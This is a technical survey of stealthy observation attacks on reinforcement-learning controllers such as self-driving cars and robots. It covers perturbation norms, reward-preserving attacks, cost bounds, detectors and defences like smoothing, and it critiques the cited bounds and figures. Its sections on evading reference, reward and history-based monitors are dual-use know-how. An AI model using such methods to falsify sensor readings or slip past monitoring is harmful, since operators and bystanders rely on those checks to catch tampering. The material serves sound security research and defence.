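# Stealthy attacks on reinforcement-learning agents: perturbation bounds, reward limits and detectability

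## Falsified sensor readings and who might notice them

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software takes actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and gradually shifts towards actions that score well. Researchers have applied it to robots, self-driving cars, drone swarms, power grids and traffic signals. A controller trained this way gets information about the world only through its sensors, so anyone who can falsify the sensor readings can redirect the machine without touching its software or motors.

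Such an attacker usually wants to stay unnoticed, because an operator who spots the tampering can intervene. Researchers have defined "unnoticed" in three main ways: the change to each reading is small, the controller's score does not fall, or the record of readings and actions is statistically close to normal. An attack can meet one definition and fail another.

### A car that holds its lane

A car that steers itself along a straight lane can serve as an example. The *state* s is the true situation at one time step, here the car's distance in metres from the centre of the lane, positive to the right. The *observation* is what the sensors deliver, such as a camera's estimate of that distance. The *action* a is the sideways correction the car makes. The *policy* π is the rule that turns an observation into an action, or into probabilities over several actions. In practice the policy is a neural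 network. In this example, it moves the car back towards the centre by half the measured distance at every step.

The agent receives a *reward* after each step, a number that measures progress on the task, such as one point for every metre travelled along the road. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. Most authors discount the return, defining it as r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. In most tasks, chance makes the return vary from run to run. The *value* of a policy is its expected return, and training searches for the policy with the highest value.

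### What the attacker changes

In an *observation attack*, the attacker changes what the controller reads but not the true state of the world. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the usual model, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the standard model of step-by-step decisions, in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action. The state-adversarial version adds an adversary ν, a rule that replaces the true state s with a falsified reading ν(s). The victim policy, which no longer learns, picks its action from π(a | ν(s)), but the next state depends on that action and the true state s.

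The attacked controller is written π∘ν. When both rules stay fixed, they behave like one ordinary policy, and the standard equation for a policy's value carries over:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a | ν(s)) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Here p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′, and R is the reward. The falsified reading appears only inside π, while everything else in the equation depends on the true state.

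Suppose the adversary subtracts one metre from every reading in the lane-keeping car. The car starts in the centre of the lane, but the reading puts it one metre to the left, so the policy moves it half a metre to the right. The next reading is −0.5, and the car moves another quarter of a metre. Its true position goes from 0 to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 0.9375, approaching one metre right of centre, while the readings approach zero, as if the car were centred. If the lane leaves 0.9 metres on each side of the car, the wheels are over the line after four steps.

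Zhang and colleagues give a similar example of a car that hits a wall because it plans its route from incorrect GPS coordinates. Luu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization*, describe a robot arm that may reach for the wrong place because an attacker has altered its camera image, even though the object on the table has not moved. They add that the same mathematics covers ordinary measurement error and sensor noise, where the adversary represents the worst case rather than a person.

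Several related models are easy to confuse with this one. In a *robust* Markov decision process, the readings are accurate but the environment varies. For example, a robot may be heavier than its designers assumed. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) notes that some papers call this problem "robust reinforcement learning". In a *partially observable* process, the readings are imperfect but follow fixed probabilities. Zhang and colleagues point out that these cannot represent an adversary who chooses the worst reading for each situation.

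The best policy can change when an adversary falsifies the agent's readings. In a three-state example from Zhang and colleagues, the policy that is best without an adversary earns nothing when an adversary misreports the state. A policy that picks actions at random keeps its reward because its actions don't depend on the reading. They also proved that some state-adversarial problems have no single policy that is best in every state against its own strongest adversary, although the same type of decision process without an adversary always has a policy that is best in every state.

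A difference in notation matters for systems with cameras. Zhang and colleagues use the same symbols for the reading and the state, as though the sensors delivered the state directly. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026), which concerns controllers that plan with a learned model of their surroundings, distinguishes images from states because changing pixels is different from changing the position they depict. In both papers, the attack leaves the true state itself unchanged.

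### Reward and cost

A single score is a poor way to describe safety. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, give the example of a vehicle that earns reward for reaching its goal quickly and must not collide with anything. A slower trip and a collision are different kinds of loss, and there is no sensible way to decide how much delay equals a collision.

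*Safe reinforcement learning* therefore uses a constrained Markov decision process, which has both a reward and a *cost* that counts safety violations. Every policy has a reward value V_r and a cost value V_c, and the goal is to maximize V_r while keeping V_c at or below a *cost limit* κ. The limit applies to the expected cost, so a policy can count as safe even if some of its runs exceed κ.

Suppose the lane-keeping car incurs a cost of one point for every step with a wheel over the line. Under the attack, it incurs a point at every step from the fourth correction on, but its reward hardly changes because it still covers the same distance along the road. Liu and colleagues call the harm of an attack its *effectiveness* and measure it as the increase in cost, V_c of π∘ν minus V_c of π. In ordinary reinforcement learning, which has no separate cost, the harm is the lost return.

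Total cost can mislead when episodes differ in length. A car that crashes in the first minute may accumulate less cost than one that straddles a lane line for an hour. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports violations per step and how often episodes end early.

### From invisible pixels to plausible histories

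The interest in stealth came from image classification. Researchers had found that tiny changes to a picture could make a neural network mislabel it, and these changes were interesting largely because people couldn't see them. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) notes that researchers usually used a simple cap on the size of the pixel changes as a proxy for invisibility. Later work on controllers used the same cap, even for inputs that nobody looks at, such as joint angles.

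A classifier labels each image separately, but a controller's action helps determine its next reading. Perturbations therefore compound over time, as *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, and the damage may take many steps to appear, according to the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The sequence also helps the defender, who can check whether each reading makes sense after the one before. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier attacks often produce readings that are inconsistent with the controller's previous ones.

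### Three observers

Whether a person or a program notices an attack depends on what they can compare it with. The lane-keeping car is an example of how much this can vary.

An observer with a *trusted reference*, such as a second sensor the attacker cannot reach, compares each reading with it. In the example, the two differ by a metre at every step, so an observer whose tolerance is below a metre detects the attack immediately. A bound on the size of the change limits how large a difference this observer can see.

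An observer who watches *reward* looks for a fall in performance. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call this "reward-based monitoring" and let the observer tolerate a small drop. The car earns its points for distance, so straying from the centre does not trigger the monitor. If the designers also deducted points for straying, detection would depend on how the error was measured. A roadside camera would record the true metre of error, but a deduction based on the car's own readings would vanish as those readings returned to zero. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the reward in deployed systems depends on the victim's own history of readings and actions, so the adversary can manipulate it too.

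The remaining observer has neither a reference nor a score, so it checks whether successive readings and actions fit normal behaviour. After the first step, the falsified readings of −1, −0.5 and −0.25 exactly match those of a car that is not under attack and is returning to the centre from one metre out. If the attack begins mid-journey, the sudden one-metre jump is the only clue. If the adversary instead adds and subtracts a metre on alternate steps, each change is as large as before, but the readings jump in a way no steering could explain. This observer would therefore distinguish between two attacks that the reference-based observer would rate as equal.

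Sun and colleagues formalize this difference by calling a falsified reading *history-aligned* if it could have followed from what the controller has recently observed, and a run of readings *trajectory-faithful* if its total distance from the true states stays under a threshold. In their example, a car approaches a pedestrian at a crosswalk. One attack erases the pedestrian from the camera image and leaves the rest of the scene nearly unchanged. The other feeds the car a smooth, self-consistent sequence of images in which it has already passed the crosswalk. This sequence fits the observed history, but anyone who knows where the car really is would spot the falsification immediately.

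Experimenters can measure the size of a falsification separately from its detectability. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025) reports both the largest change to any part of a reading and how well a detector identified abnormal actions. One of the rival attacks in the paper's comparison takes over an agent's actions directly without changing any readings, so a bound on the size of changes to readings does not limit it.

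### Alarms and what follows them

Normal operation varies, so each observer needs a rule for deciding when a deviation is large enough to matter. A detector typically scores how unusual its observations are and raises an alarm when the score passes a *threshold*. Raising the threshold reduces *false alarms* (alarms without an attack) but increases *missed attacks* (attacks that raise no alarm).

Franzmeyer and colleagues keep a running total of anomaly scores and set its alarm threshold so that the false-alarm rate is 3%. If one episode in a thousand is an attack, that rate produces about thirty false alarms for each real one, even if the detector catches every attack. Operators who have to investigate them all may well stop taking alarms seriously.

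A detector's delay matters as much as its accuracy. The lane-keeping car crosses the line after four steps, so a detector that needs ten steps of evidence will raise the alarm too late. Detectors that keep running totals are prone to this because the totals take time to accumulate. Reward monitoring has the same problem when the task gives its reward only at the end.

An alarm also can't prevent harm unless the controller has a fallback, such as stopping, switching to another sensor or handing over to a person. Stopping is usually an option for a warehouse robot but not for a drone above a crowd. Franzmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that a fallback may not exist in the real world. In their experiments, they assume one does and set the attacker's gain to zero in every episode that the detector flags. This is generous to the defender, because even an alarm at the last step counts as preventing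 all the harm.

### What the attacker knows

Most studies assume the attacker can alter readings, then vary what else the attacker has. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the *white-box* setting as one where the attacker has the policy's structure and parameters, the training algorithm and information about the environment. Sun and colleagues also assume the attacker knows every deployed defence and the true state in real time. Few real attackers would have all this. Zhu and colleagues defend the assumption for auditing, because tests with weaker attackers may miss vulnerabilities.

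In the *black-box* setting, the attacker cannot see the policy's internals. The attacker may still be able to query the policy, or to train a substitute policy in an unattacked copy of the environment, hoping that attacks that work on the substitute will also work on the victim. In the *grey-box* setting, the attacker has partial knowledge.

Fan and colleagues show that an attacker may need little access to its victim. Their attacker has 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and a matching practice environment, and it reads the live observations during the attack. It has no access to the victim's parameters and makes no test queries. In 12 of 15 combinations of task and perturbation bound, it caused more safety cost than every rival with the same access. In 7 of those 12, it also beat attacks that used the victim's own internal estimates of reward and cost. Keeping a policy's parameters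 secret is therefore weak protection if recordings of its behaviour are public.

*Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) studies attacks on teams of agents by attackers who lack even the recorded actions. One attacker can read and change observations, like an eavesdropper between sensor and controller. The other can only change observations without reading them, as in GPS spoofing. Both knew the dimensions and numerical range of the observations, and both could disrupt the teams' cooperation.

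An attacker's knowledge also affects which kind of stealth it can achieve. A blind attacker can keep every change small, because it needs to know only the sensor's numerical range. Matching normal behaviour requires more knowledge, and the adversary in Franzmeyer and colleagues' model uses the true state and the victim's whole history of readings and actions. The constant one-metre shift on the lane-keeping car looks normal without any of this information only because a straight road looks much the same one metre to the side.

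## Limiting the size of the change to each reading

The oldest of the three definitions of stealth allows the attacker to change each reading only slightly. Liu and colleagues write this as a condition on the falsified reading s′ when the true reading is s:

‖s′ − s‖ₚ ≤ ε

The readings that satisfy the condition form an *ℓp ball* of radius ε around the true reading. The double bars stand for a *norm*, which measures the size of a list of numbers, and p specifies which norm is used. A change within ε under one norm may exceed ε under another.

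### One change, three sizes

Suppose a small robot has three range sensors, each of which gives the distance in metres to the nearest obstacle in one direction. An attacker changes some or all of the three numbers. The *ℓ∞ norm* of the change is the largest of the three individual changes. The *ℓ2 norm* is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of their squares. The *ℓ0 norm* is the number of sensors whose readings changed at all. (Strictly speaking it isn't a norm, because doubling every change leaves the count the same, but the name has stuck.)

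| Change to the three readings (metres) | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 3 |
| 0.15, 0, 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1 |

An ℓ∞ limit of 0.12 allows only the first change, while an ℓ2 limit of 0.16 allows only the second. An ℓ0 limit of one sensor also allows only the second change, and would still allow it if the 0.15 were 15, because ℓ0 ignores magnitude.

The ℓ0 norm suits an attacker who has taken over a few sensors and can make them report anything. It also suits a sticker on a road sign, which greatly changes some pixels in a camera image and leaves the rest unchanged. The ℓ∞ norm suits an attacker who can reach every sensor but must keep each change small. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers commonly use ℓ∞ for images and often prefer ℓ2 for physical quantities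 such as positions and speeds.

The gap between the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms grows with the number of readings. If an attacker changes each of d readings by ε, the ℓ∞ norm of the change is ε but the ℓ2 norm is ε√d. For an image of 84 by 84 pixels, √d is 84, so changing every pixel by 0.01 gives an ℓ2 norm of 0.84.

The same arithmetic, in reverse, converts a fixed ℓ2 budget into a change per reading. Franzmeyer and colleagues use ℓ2 budgets of 0.05 and 0.2 in simulated tasks with up to 17 readings. A budget of 0.2 spread evenly over 17 readings allows a change of about 0.05 to each, but the attacker could instead change a single reading by 0.2.

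### Units and scaling

The effect of a given ε also depends on the units of the readings. The three range sensors all measure in metres, but most controllers receive readings in a mixture of units. Suppose the lane-keeping car reads its position within 2 metres of the centre, its speed up to 40 metres per second and its heading within 0.1 radians of straight ahead. An ℓ∞ bound of 0.05 on these raw numbers allows errors of up to 5 centimetres in position, 0.05 metres per second in speed and 0.05 radians, or about three degrees, in heading. The speed error is negligible, but the heading error is half the largest heading the sensor can report.

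Experimenters usually rescale the readings first, which changes what the bound allows. If the car's designers divide each reading by its maximum, the same ε of 0.05 allows errors of up to 10 centimetres, 2 metres per second and 0.3 degrees. The allowed speed error is forty times larger than without rescaling, and the allowed heading error is ten times smaller. Franzmeyer and colleagues normalise by the largest absolute observation. Dividing by the standard deviation instead would change the allowed errors again.

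Budgets from different tasks are therefore not comparable. An ℓ∞ bound of 0.01 on a video game's pixels is not five times stealthier than an ℓ2 bound of 0.05 on a robot's normalised joint angles. To judge whether a change would pass unnoticed, an evaluator has to convert ε back into physical units and compare it with the sensor's normal error. A change of half a metre can fall within the normal error of a cheap GPS receiver, but a change of half a degree stands out on a joint sensor accurate to a hundredth of a degree.

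### Limits on a whole episode

A bound on the size of each change still allows the attacker to falsify every reading in the episode. Franzmeyer and colleagues use a per-step bound, where the change φₜ at each time step t must satisfy ‖φₜ‖₂ ≤ B. They note that other work limits the total change over the whole episode, for example by requiring that the sum of the squared changes stay below B².

Per-step and episode limits differ greatly in long episodes. An attacker who changes every reading by a per-step limit of 0.2 for 300 steps makes a total change of 0.2 × √300, or about 3.5. Under an episode limit of 0.2, the attacker can change each reading by only about 0.012 if the change is spread evenly, or change a single reading by the full 0.2. The trajectory-faithful condition of Sun, Liu and colleagues is an episode limit, because it caps the total distance between falsified and true states.

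A third option is to limit the number of steps at which the attacker interferes. Early attacks changed every reading. Later ones changed every Nth reading, or only the readings at which the agent strongly preferred one action. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) reduced the number of steps the most, in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In their *critical point attack*, the attacker predicts how the situation will develop, estimates the damage from each possible intervention and chooses the most damaging one. It succeeded with one falsified step in TORCS, a car-racing simulator, and with two in the Atari games Pong and Breakout. Their *antagonist attack* learns which moments are critical without expert knowledge of the task. It needed fewer than five steps in four simulated robot tasks.

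Attacking only a few steps leaves some detectors with very little evidence, because one false reading in an episode hardly changes a running total of anomalies. But if the size of the change has no limit, that reading may jump in a way that a simple check of consecutive values would catch. The results also show that the number of attacked steps is a poor guide to harm. A racing car can leave the track after one wrong steering command, even if every later reading is accurate.

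### One pattern for every frame

Attackers can also apply the same small change at every step. Earlier attacks calculated a new change for each reading, which took time and sometimes meant pausing the task. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that instead uses a *universal perturbation*, a fixed pattern prepared in advance that misleads the policy in almost any situation. Adding it took about 0.027 milliseconds per step, compared with 1.8 milliseconds for earlier attacks.

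They tested three versions on three types of agent playing Breakout, Freeway and Pong. The attacks removed up to 100% of the agents' return, even with an ℓ∞ bound of 0.01. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that bound lets each pixel change by about 2.5 brightness levels out of 255. Two simulated robot tasks gave similar results. All of these attacks were white-box.

Game-playing agents usually combine several recent frames into one state, and some earlier attacks had to alter all of those frames at once, including ones the agent had already stored. One version of the universal perturbation adds the same pattern to every frame as it arrives, so the attacker does not need to alter the agent's memory.

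Tekgul and colleagues required perturbations to have a small norm because they expected this to help the attacker evade human observers and anomaly detectors. The same paper presents a detector that, by their account, catches all of these perturbations, so the small norm evidently did not hide the attack from a program designed to detect it.

More recent work has tried to do more harm with the same budget. The 2025 paper by Zhang, Duan and colleagues illustrates this with a four-wheeled robot that has to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. When the attacker spread its changes evenly over all the readings, the robot wandered a little but still reached the goal. When the attacker concentrated the same budget on the readings that describe what lies ahead, the robot ran into hazards and never reached the goal.

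The STAR attack learns which readings matter and leaves the others mostly alone. It also tries to steer the robot into situations where the policy is easier to mislead. According to the STAR paper, older attacks had the wrong target because they pushed the policy as far as possible from its usual action. An agent can often recover from an unusual action by taking a different route to the same reward, so a large change in behaviour may reduce its reward only slightly.

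How much an attacker gains by concentrating changes on a few readings depends on the norm. Under an ℓ2 limit, an attacker who leaves most readings alone can change the rest by more. An ℓ∞ limit caps the change to each reading separately, so leaving some alone doesn't allow larger changes to the others, although it does leave fewer false readings to detect. Under either limit, one attack can cause a slight detour while another with the same ε causes complete failure.

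### Distance as people see it

Norms are also a rough substitute for human perception. Moving an image one pixel to the left can change the pixels along the edge of every object by their full range, which makes the ℓ∞ norm of the change very large, yet few people would notice. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, therefore uses a *perceptual distance* called LPIPS. LPIPS passes the original and altered images through a neural network trained on visual tasks and adds up the weighted differences in the network's internal activity at several layers. It matches people's judgements of similarity better than pixel comparisons do.

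Korkmaz compared a standard norm-based attack, the Carlini–Wagner method, with simple edits such as blurring and rotation. The Carlini–Wagner attack uses the victim's own network to search for the smallest change that alters its preferred action. The edits need no knowledge of the victim at all. The results for two Atari games show the share of performance lost and the perceptual distance from the original image:

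| Change to the image | Pong: loss | Pong: distance | Bank Heist: loss | Bank Heist: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.995 | 0.613 | 0.982 | 0.066 |
| Blurring | 1.000 | 0.035 | 0.979 | 0.167 |
| Rotation (3° and 1.4°) | 0.990 | 0.102 | 0.997 | 0.052 |
| Shift of one or two pixels | 1.000 | 0.246 | 0.985 | 0.049 |
| Perspective change | 0.996 | 0.014 | 0.998 | 0.040 |

In Pong, a slight perspective change did as much damage as the norm-based attack at less than a fortieth of the perceptual distance from the original. In Bank Heist, however, blurring was perceptually further from the original than the Carlini–Wagner attack was. The Pong result still undermines the assumption that the attack with the smallest norm is also the hardest to see.

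Perceptual distance applies only to images, so it cannot replace a norm for joint angles or GPS coordinates. It approximates the difference a person would notice between two pictures side by side, but an operator watching a live camera feed rarely has the original picture for comparison. A program that checks pixel statistics may respond to different features from those a person notices.

### How much harm a bounded change can do

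Limiting the change to each reading might guarantee a limit on the harm. Liu and colleagues proved two such results for safe reinforcement learning, where harm means added cost. Both assume that the policy is smooth, meaning that similar readings lead to similar action probabilities. Both use *total variation distance* to compare the action probabilities for two readings. This is the largest difference between the probabilities of choosing from the same set of actions. A policy is *L-Lipschitz* if, for any two readings, this distance is at most L times the distance between the readings.

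The first result concerns an attacker who falsifies one reading and leaves all later ones alone. The expected discounted cost from state s then rises by at most

2Lε (p C + γC / (1 − γ))

Here C is the largest possible cost in one step, γ is the discount factor and p is the highest probability, over all actions, of entering an unsafe state at the next step. The falsified reading moves the action probabilities by at most Lε in total variation, so the changes summed over all actions are at most 2Lε. The bracket is the worst cost any action could lead to, which is an immediate violation with probability p followed by a violation at every later step.

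With L = 1, ε = 0.05, γ = 0.99, C = 1 and p = 0.1, the first factor is 0.1 and the bracket is 0.1 + 99, so the bound is 9.91. The total discounted cost cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100, which a policy would reach by violating the limit at every step. One falsified reading can therefore add at most about a tenth of the maximum. This guarantee is weak for an operator whose cost limit is, say, 5.

Liu and colleagues interpret the term p as a reason to keep a safe distance from unsafe states. With these numbers, however, reducing p from 0.1 to zero lowers the bound only from 9.91 to 9.90, because nearly all of the bound comes from the assumption that later violations never end.

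The second result covers an attacker who falsifies every reading. If the policy satisfies the cost limit κ without an attack and the smoothness condition holds everywhere, the expected cost under attack is at most

κ + 2LεC (1/(1 − γ) + 4γLε/(1 − γ)²) (p + γ/(1 − γ))

where p is now the highest such probability in any state. With the same values, the first bracket is 100 + 1,980 and the second is 99.1, so the bound is κ plus about 20,613. Since the cost cannot exceed 100 in any case, the result gives no information here. Even with κ at zero, the bound falls below 100 only when ε is less than about 0.0025, a twentieth of the value in the example. The cause is the factor (1 − γ)², which becomes tiny when the controller plans far ahead. Liu and colleagues call the bound tight because the added cost disappears when ε or L goes to zero, but that doesn't make it close to the true cost at any practical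 value.

The smoothness assumption also limits the theorems to policies that choose their actions partly at random. The lane-keeping car always moves back by exactly half the measured distance, so two different readings, however close, produce two different actions with certainty. The total variation distance between those actions is 1, and no finite L satisfies the condition. Rescaling the readings does not help, because the bounds depend only on the product of ε and L, and dividing every reading by ten makes ε ten times smaller and L ten times larger.

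### The observer a norm bound assumes

None of this addresses whether anyone would notice the change. Liu and colleagues treat the change as stealthy in size by definition, because the attacker may only choose readings inside the ball. Russo and Proutiere (2021) dispute this step in *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*. They study attackers who replace the controller's actions instead of its readings, but their objection applies equally to both.

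They first define a constrained attack in the usual way, with every false signal within distance ε of the true one, and argue that such attacks are in general not stealthy. A limit on distance helps the attacker only if the defender has a trustworthy signal for comparison and measures the difference as the attacker does. Many defenders have no such signal, and the attacker may not know what measure the others use. An attack designed to stay within an ℓ∞ limit could be detected by a defender who adds up small differences over many sensors, which is closer to the ℓ2 norm.

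Russo and Proutiere also object that a distance limit ignores the system's dynamics. It requires each reading to be close to the true value, but doesn't require successive readings to be consistent with each other. In a simulator without random noise, the last state and the action determine the next state exactly, so an observer who knows the physics could detect any change that breaks this pattern, even one in the sixth decimal place. The same observer might be unable to detect a large falsification that respects the physics, as with the car whose position always reads one metre to the left. Russo and Proutiere conclude that stealth should be measured by how quickly a statistical test can detect the attack, and add that an attack could satisfy both this condition and a distance limit.

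They also have a reason for caring more about detection than about robust policies. For attacks on actions, their bound on the lost return depends on how much a replaced action can change the next state, not on the policy. They take this as a hint that in some systems no policy would be robust. The evidence is weak, because their bound has the same problem as the episodic one above. At γ = 0.99, its constant is 19,800 times the maximum reward per step, while the whole return cannot exceed 100 times that reward.

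The objection seems right about stealth, but a norm bound is still a sensible definition when the observer has a trusted reference. If the car has an independent position sensor and an alarm that sounds when the two position readings differ by 20 centimetres, an attacker who wants to avoid the alarm must keep the altered reading within an ℓ∞ ball.

### Small bounds and the defences that need them

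The best reply to Russo and Proutiere is that a small bound can limit the damage from an attack, even if it is a poor guide to whether the attack can be detected. For example, if the lane-keeping car starts from the centre, it can never stray further from it than the largest error in its readings, whatever sequence of errors the attacker chooses. With a bound of 5 centimetres, the car stays within 5 centimetres of the centre even if nobody detects the attack.

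Neural networks are less predictable. In CartPole, a simulated task in which a cart balances a pole, Franzmeyer and colleagues report that a trained adversary with a budget of 0.05 cut the victim's reward from 500 to 9.4. Quadrupling the budget to 0.2 lowered the reward only slightly further, to 9.3. In Hopper, where a one-legged robot earns reward for moving forward, the budget mattered much more. The reward fell from 958 to 144 with the smaller budget and to −762 with the larger one. A small bound alone therefore protects some controllers but not others.

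The reply works better when the controller also has a defence such as *randomised smoothing*, which adds random noise to each reading before the policy uses it. If the noise is large compared with the attacker's change, the noisy versions of the true and false readings mostly overlap, so the policy can't respond very differently to them. For normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, an ℓ2 change of 0.05 can alter the probability of any action by at most about 0.10, and a change of 0.2 can alter it by at most about 0.38. Smoothing thus gives even a deterministic policy the kind of smoothness that the cost bounds require.

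More noise would give more protection, but it would also make the controller perform worse. The guarantee also weakens over time. If the attacker shifts 300 successive readings by 0.05, the distributions of noisy readings with and without the attack overlap by only about 3%, so in theory the controller's behaviour over the whole episode could be almost completely different. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how much smoothing helps against an attacker with a per-step budget.

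Franzmeyer and colleagues tested it alongside *adversarial pretraining*, in which the victim learns together with an adversary that falsifies its readings. They used the training method from *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*. Their measure is the attacker's score, the victim's loss of return on a scale where zero is no loss and 100 is roughly the worst that any attack achieved. The appendix lists these scores, with standard deviations:

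| Attack | Budget | No defence | Smoothing | Adversarial pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained adversary | 0.05 | 85 ± 7 | 50 ± 5 | 75 ± 4 |
| Trained adversary | 0.2 | 87 ± 6 | 72 ± 3 | 79 ± 6 |
| Minimum-norm attack | 0.05 | 3 ± 7 | 64 ± 6 | – |
| Minimum-norm attack | 0.2 | 97 ± 3 | 97 ± 3 | – |

Against the trained adversary, smoothing reduced the attacker's score by 35 points at the small budget and 15 at the large one. Adversarial pretraining reduced it by 10 and 8 points, which is not much more than the spread of the results. So smoothing works better against small changes, as claimed in the reply, but the attacker kept more than half of its effect even at the small budget.

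The main text of the paper reports a larger benefit. It credits smoothing with an average improvement of 61% at the small budget, which it gives as 0.02 in one sentence and 0.05 in another (the appendix uses 0.05). The appendix doesn't support the 61% figure. The only difference of 61 in the table is for the minimum-norm attack, where the attacker's score rose from 3 to 64 with smoothing in place. A separate table confirms the low starting score, showing that the undefended victim kept 485 of its 500 points in CartPole, the only task used to test this attack. The score may have risen because the noise itself upset the balancing controller. The 35-point reduction is the figure to use.

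Other defences show a similar decline. Tekgul and colleagues found that agents trained to keep their actions stable under small changes lost much of their protection at ℓ∞ bounds of 0.05 and above. In Pong, universal perturbations destroyed their performance. Korkmaz found that agents with this kind of adversarial training were more vulnerable than ordinarily trained agents to several of the simple image edits, which fall outside the bound used in training.

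All of these defences depend on the attacker's changes being small, which the defender usually can't control. Franzmeyer and colleagues note that large changes are feasible in practice, citing printed-patch attacks on camera systems and malicious network traffic that evades detection. A defender with an independent sensor can force a stealthy attacker to keep changes small, because larger ones would show up when the two sensors' readings are compared. Without one, the defender has to guess the attacker's limit ε, and smoothing tuned for 0.05 protects much less against an attacker who uses 0.2.

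## Limiting the drop in reward

An operator without a second sensor can still monitor how well a machine does its job. If a delivery robot starts delivering half as many parcels, someone will investigate, whatever its sensors show. An attacker who wants to avoid this has to keep the reward roughly unchanged. Liu and colleagues used this idea to define stealthy attacks in safe reinforcement learning.

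Alongside effectiveness, the increase in expected cost, they measure *reward stealthiness*, the change in expected return:

J_E(ν, π) = V_c(π∘ν) − V_c(π)

J_S(ν, π) = V_r(π∘ν) − V_r(π)

An attack is effective if J_E is greater than zero and stealthy if J_S is zero or more. Suppose a warehouse robot with a cost limit of 5 normally has a return of 200 and a cost of 1. Under attack, its return is 203 and its cost is 12. The attack raises the cost by 11 (J_E) and the return by 3 (J_S), so it is both effective and stealthy.

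If the cost had risen only from 1 to 2, the attack would still count as effective, although the robot would be well within its limit. *PNAct* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition that requires the cost to rise and to exceed the limit κ.

Liu and colleagues discount both values, so a later loss counts for less. Suppose an attack makes the victim gain one point at the first step and lose ten points 300 steps later. With γ = 0.99, the late loss counts for only 10 × 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.5 points, so J_S is about +0.5. An operator who adds up the points without discounting would see a drop of nine.

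Reward was chosen as the signal to monitor because it is usually easy to measure. Sensors can provide speed, acceleration and distance to the goal, while safety violations may be rare yes-or-no events that nobody notices until a collision. This argument doesn't fit all of the experiments. In some tasks, a simulated robot earns reward for running fast and incurs cost for exceeding a speed limit, so an operator who measures speed to check the reward could also check the limit. The criterion suits hazards that routine measurements miss, such as passing too close to a person.

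### Why harm needs its own measure

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the harm is the lost return, which is −J_S. If the warehouse robot's return falls from 200 to 150, the harm is 50 and J_S is −50. An attacker whose only aim is to lower the reward the operator sees therefore cannot succeed and also pass the stealth test, which requires preserving that reward.

Limiting the drop in reward doesn't conflict with the attacker's goal if that goal is something other than lowering the reward. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) models an attacker who maximizes its own reward, which "often corresponds to minimizing the victim's value" but need not. An attacker who wants a delivery robot to pass a particular window, for example, doesn't mind if the parcels arrive on time. In safe reinforcement learning, the attacker tries to increase the safety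 cost, which can rise while the return stays the same.

False readings can even raise the return of a safe policy. Such a policy gives up some reward to stay within its cost limit, and false readings can push it towards *tempting policies*, which earn more by breaking the limit. A policy that already earns the highest possible return cannot gain from false readings, because π∘ν, the policy combined with the attack, is itself a policy and no policy earns more.

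### How large a drop to tolerate

An attack that barely lowers reward can still fail the strict test. Liu and colleagues tested an attack designed to maximize cost in a simulated task where a drone earns reward for flying fast. The attack raised the cost from 0 to 79 and lowered the return from 346.1 to 339.6. The drop is less than 2%, but J_S, the change in return, is −6.5, so the attack is not stealthy by their definition.

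Fan and colleagues found something similar in the MetaDrive driving simulator. Without an attack, the car's average return was 256.5. Under attacks with three increasing perturbation bounds, its average return was 254.7, 255.8 and 246.7, and its cost rose from 0.01 to as much as 11.93. Fan and colleagues describe the return as essentially unchanged, but all three attacks fail the strict test.

Allowing a *tolerated drop* τ solves this problem. An attack then counts as stealthy if J_S ≥ −τ, and τ = 0 gives the original definition. If τ is 5% of the normal return, all of these attacks qualify as stealthy. If it is 3%, the MetaDrive attack with the largest bound does not, because it lowered the return by 3.8%.

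Expressing τ as a percentage causes its own problems. *Planning Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in MDPs with Observation-Based Triggers* (Wei, Han and colleagues, 2025) requires a policy's value to exceed a fixed share of the best possible value, such as 95%. This works only if values are positive. If every step costs a point and the best possible value is −100, then 95% of it is −95, which no policy can reach. Adding a constant bonus to every step also changes the percentage lost. A loss of 10 points is 10% of a return of 100, but if the designers add 9 points to each of 100 steps, the return becomes 1,000 and the same loss is only 1%.

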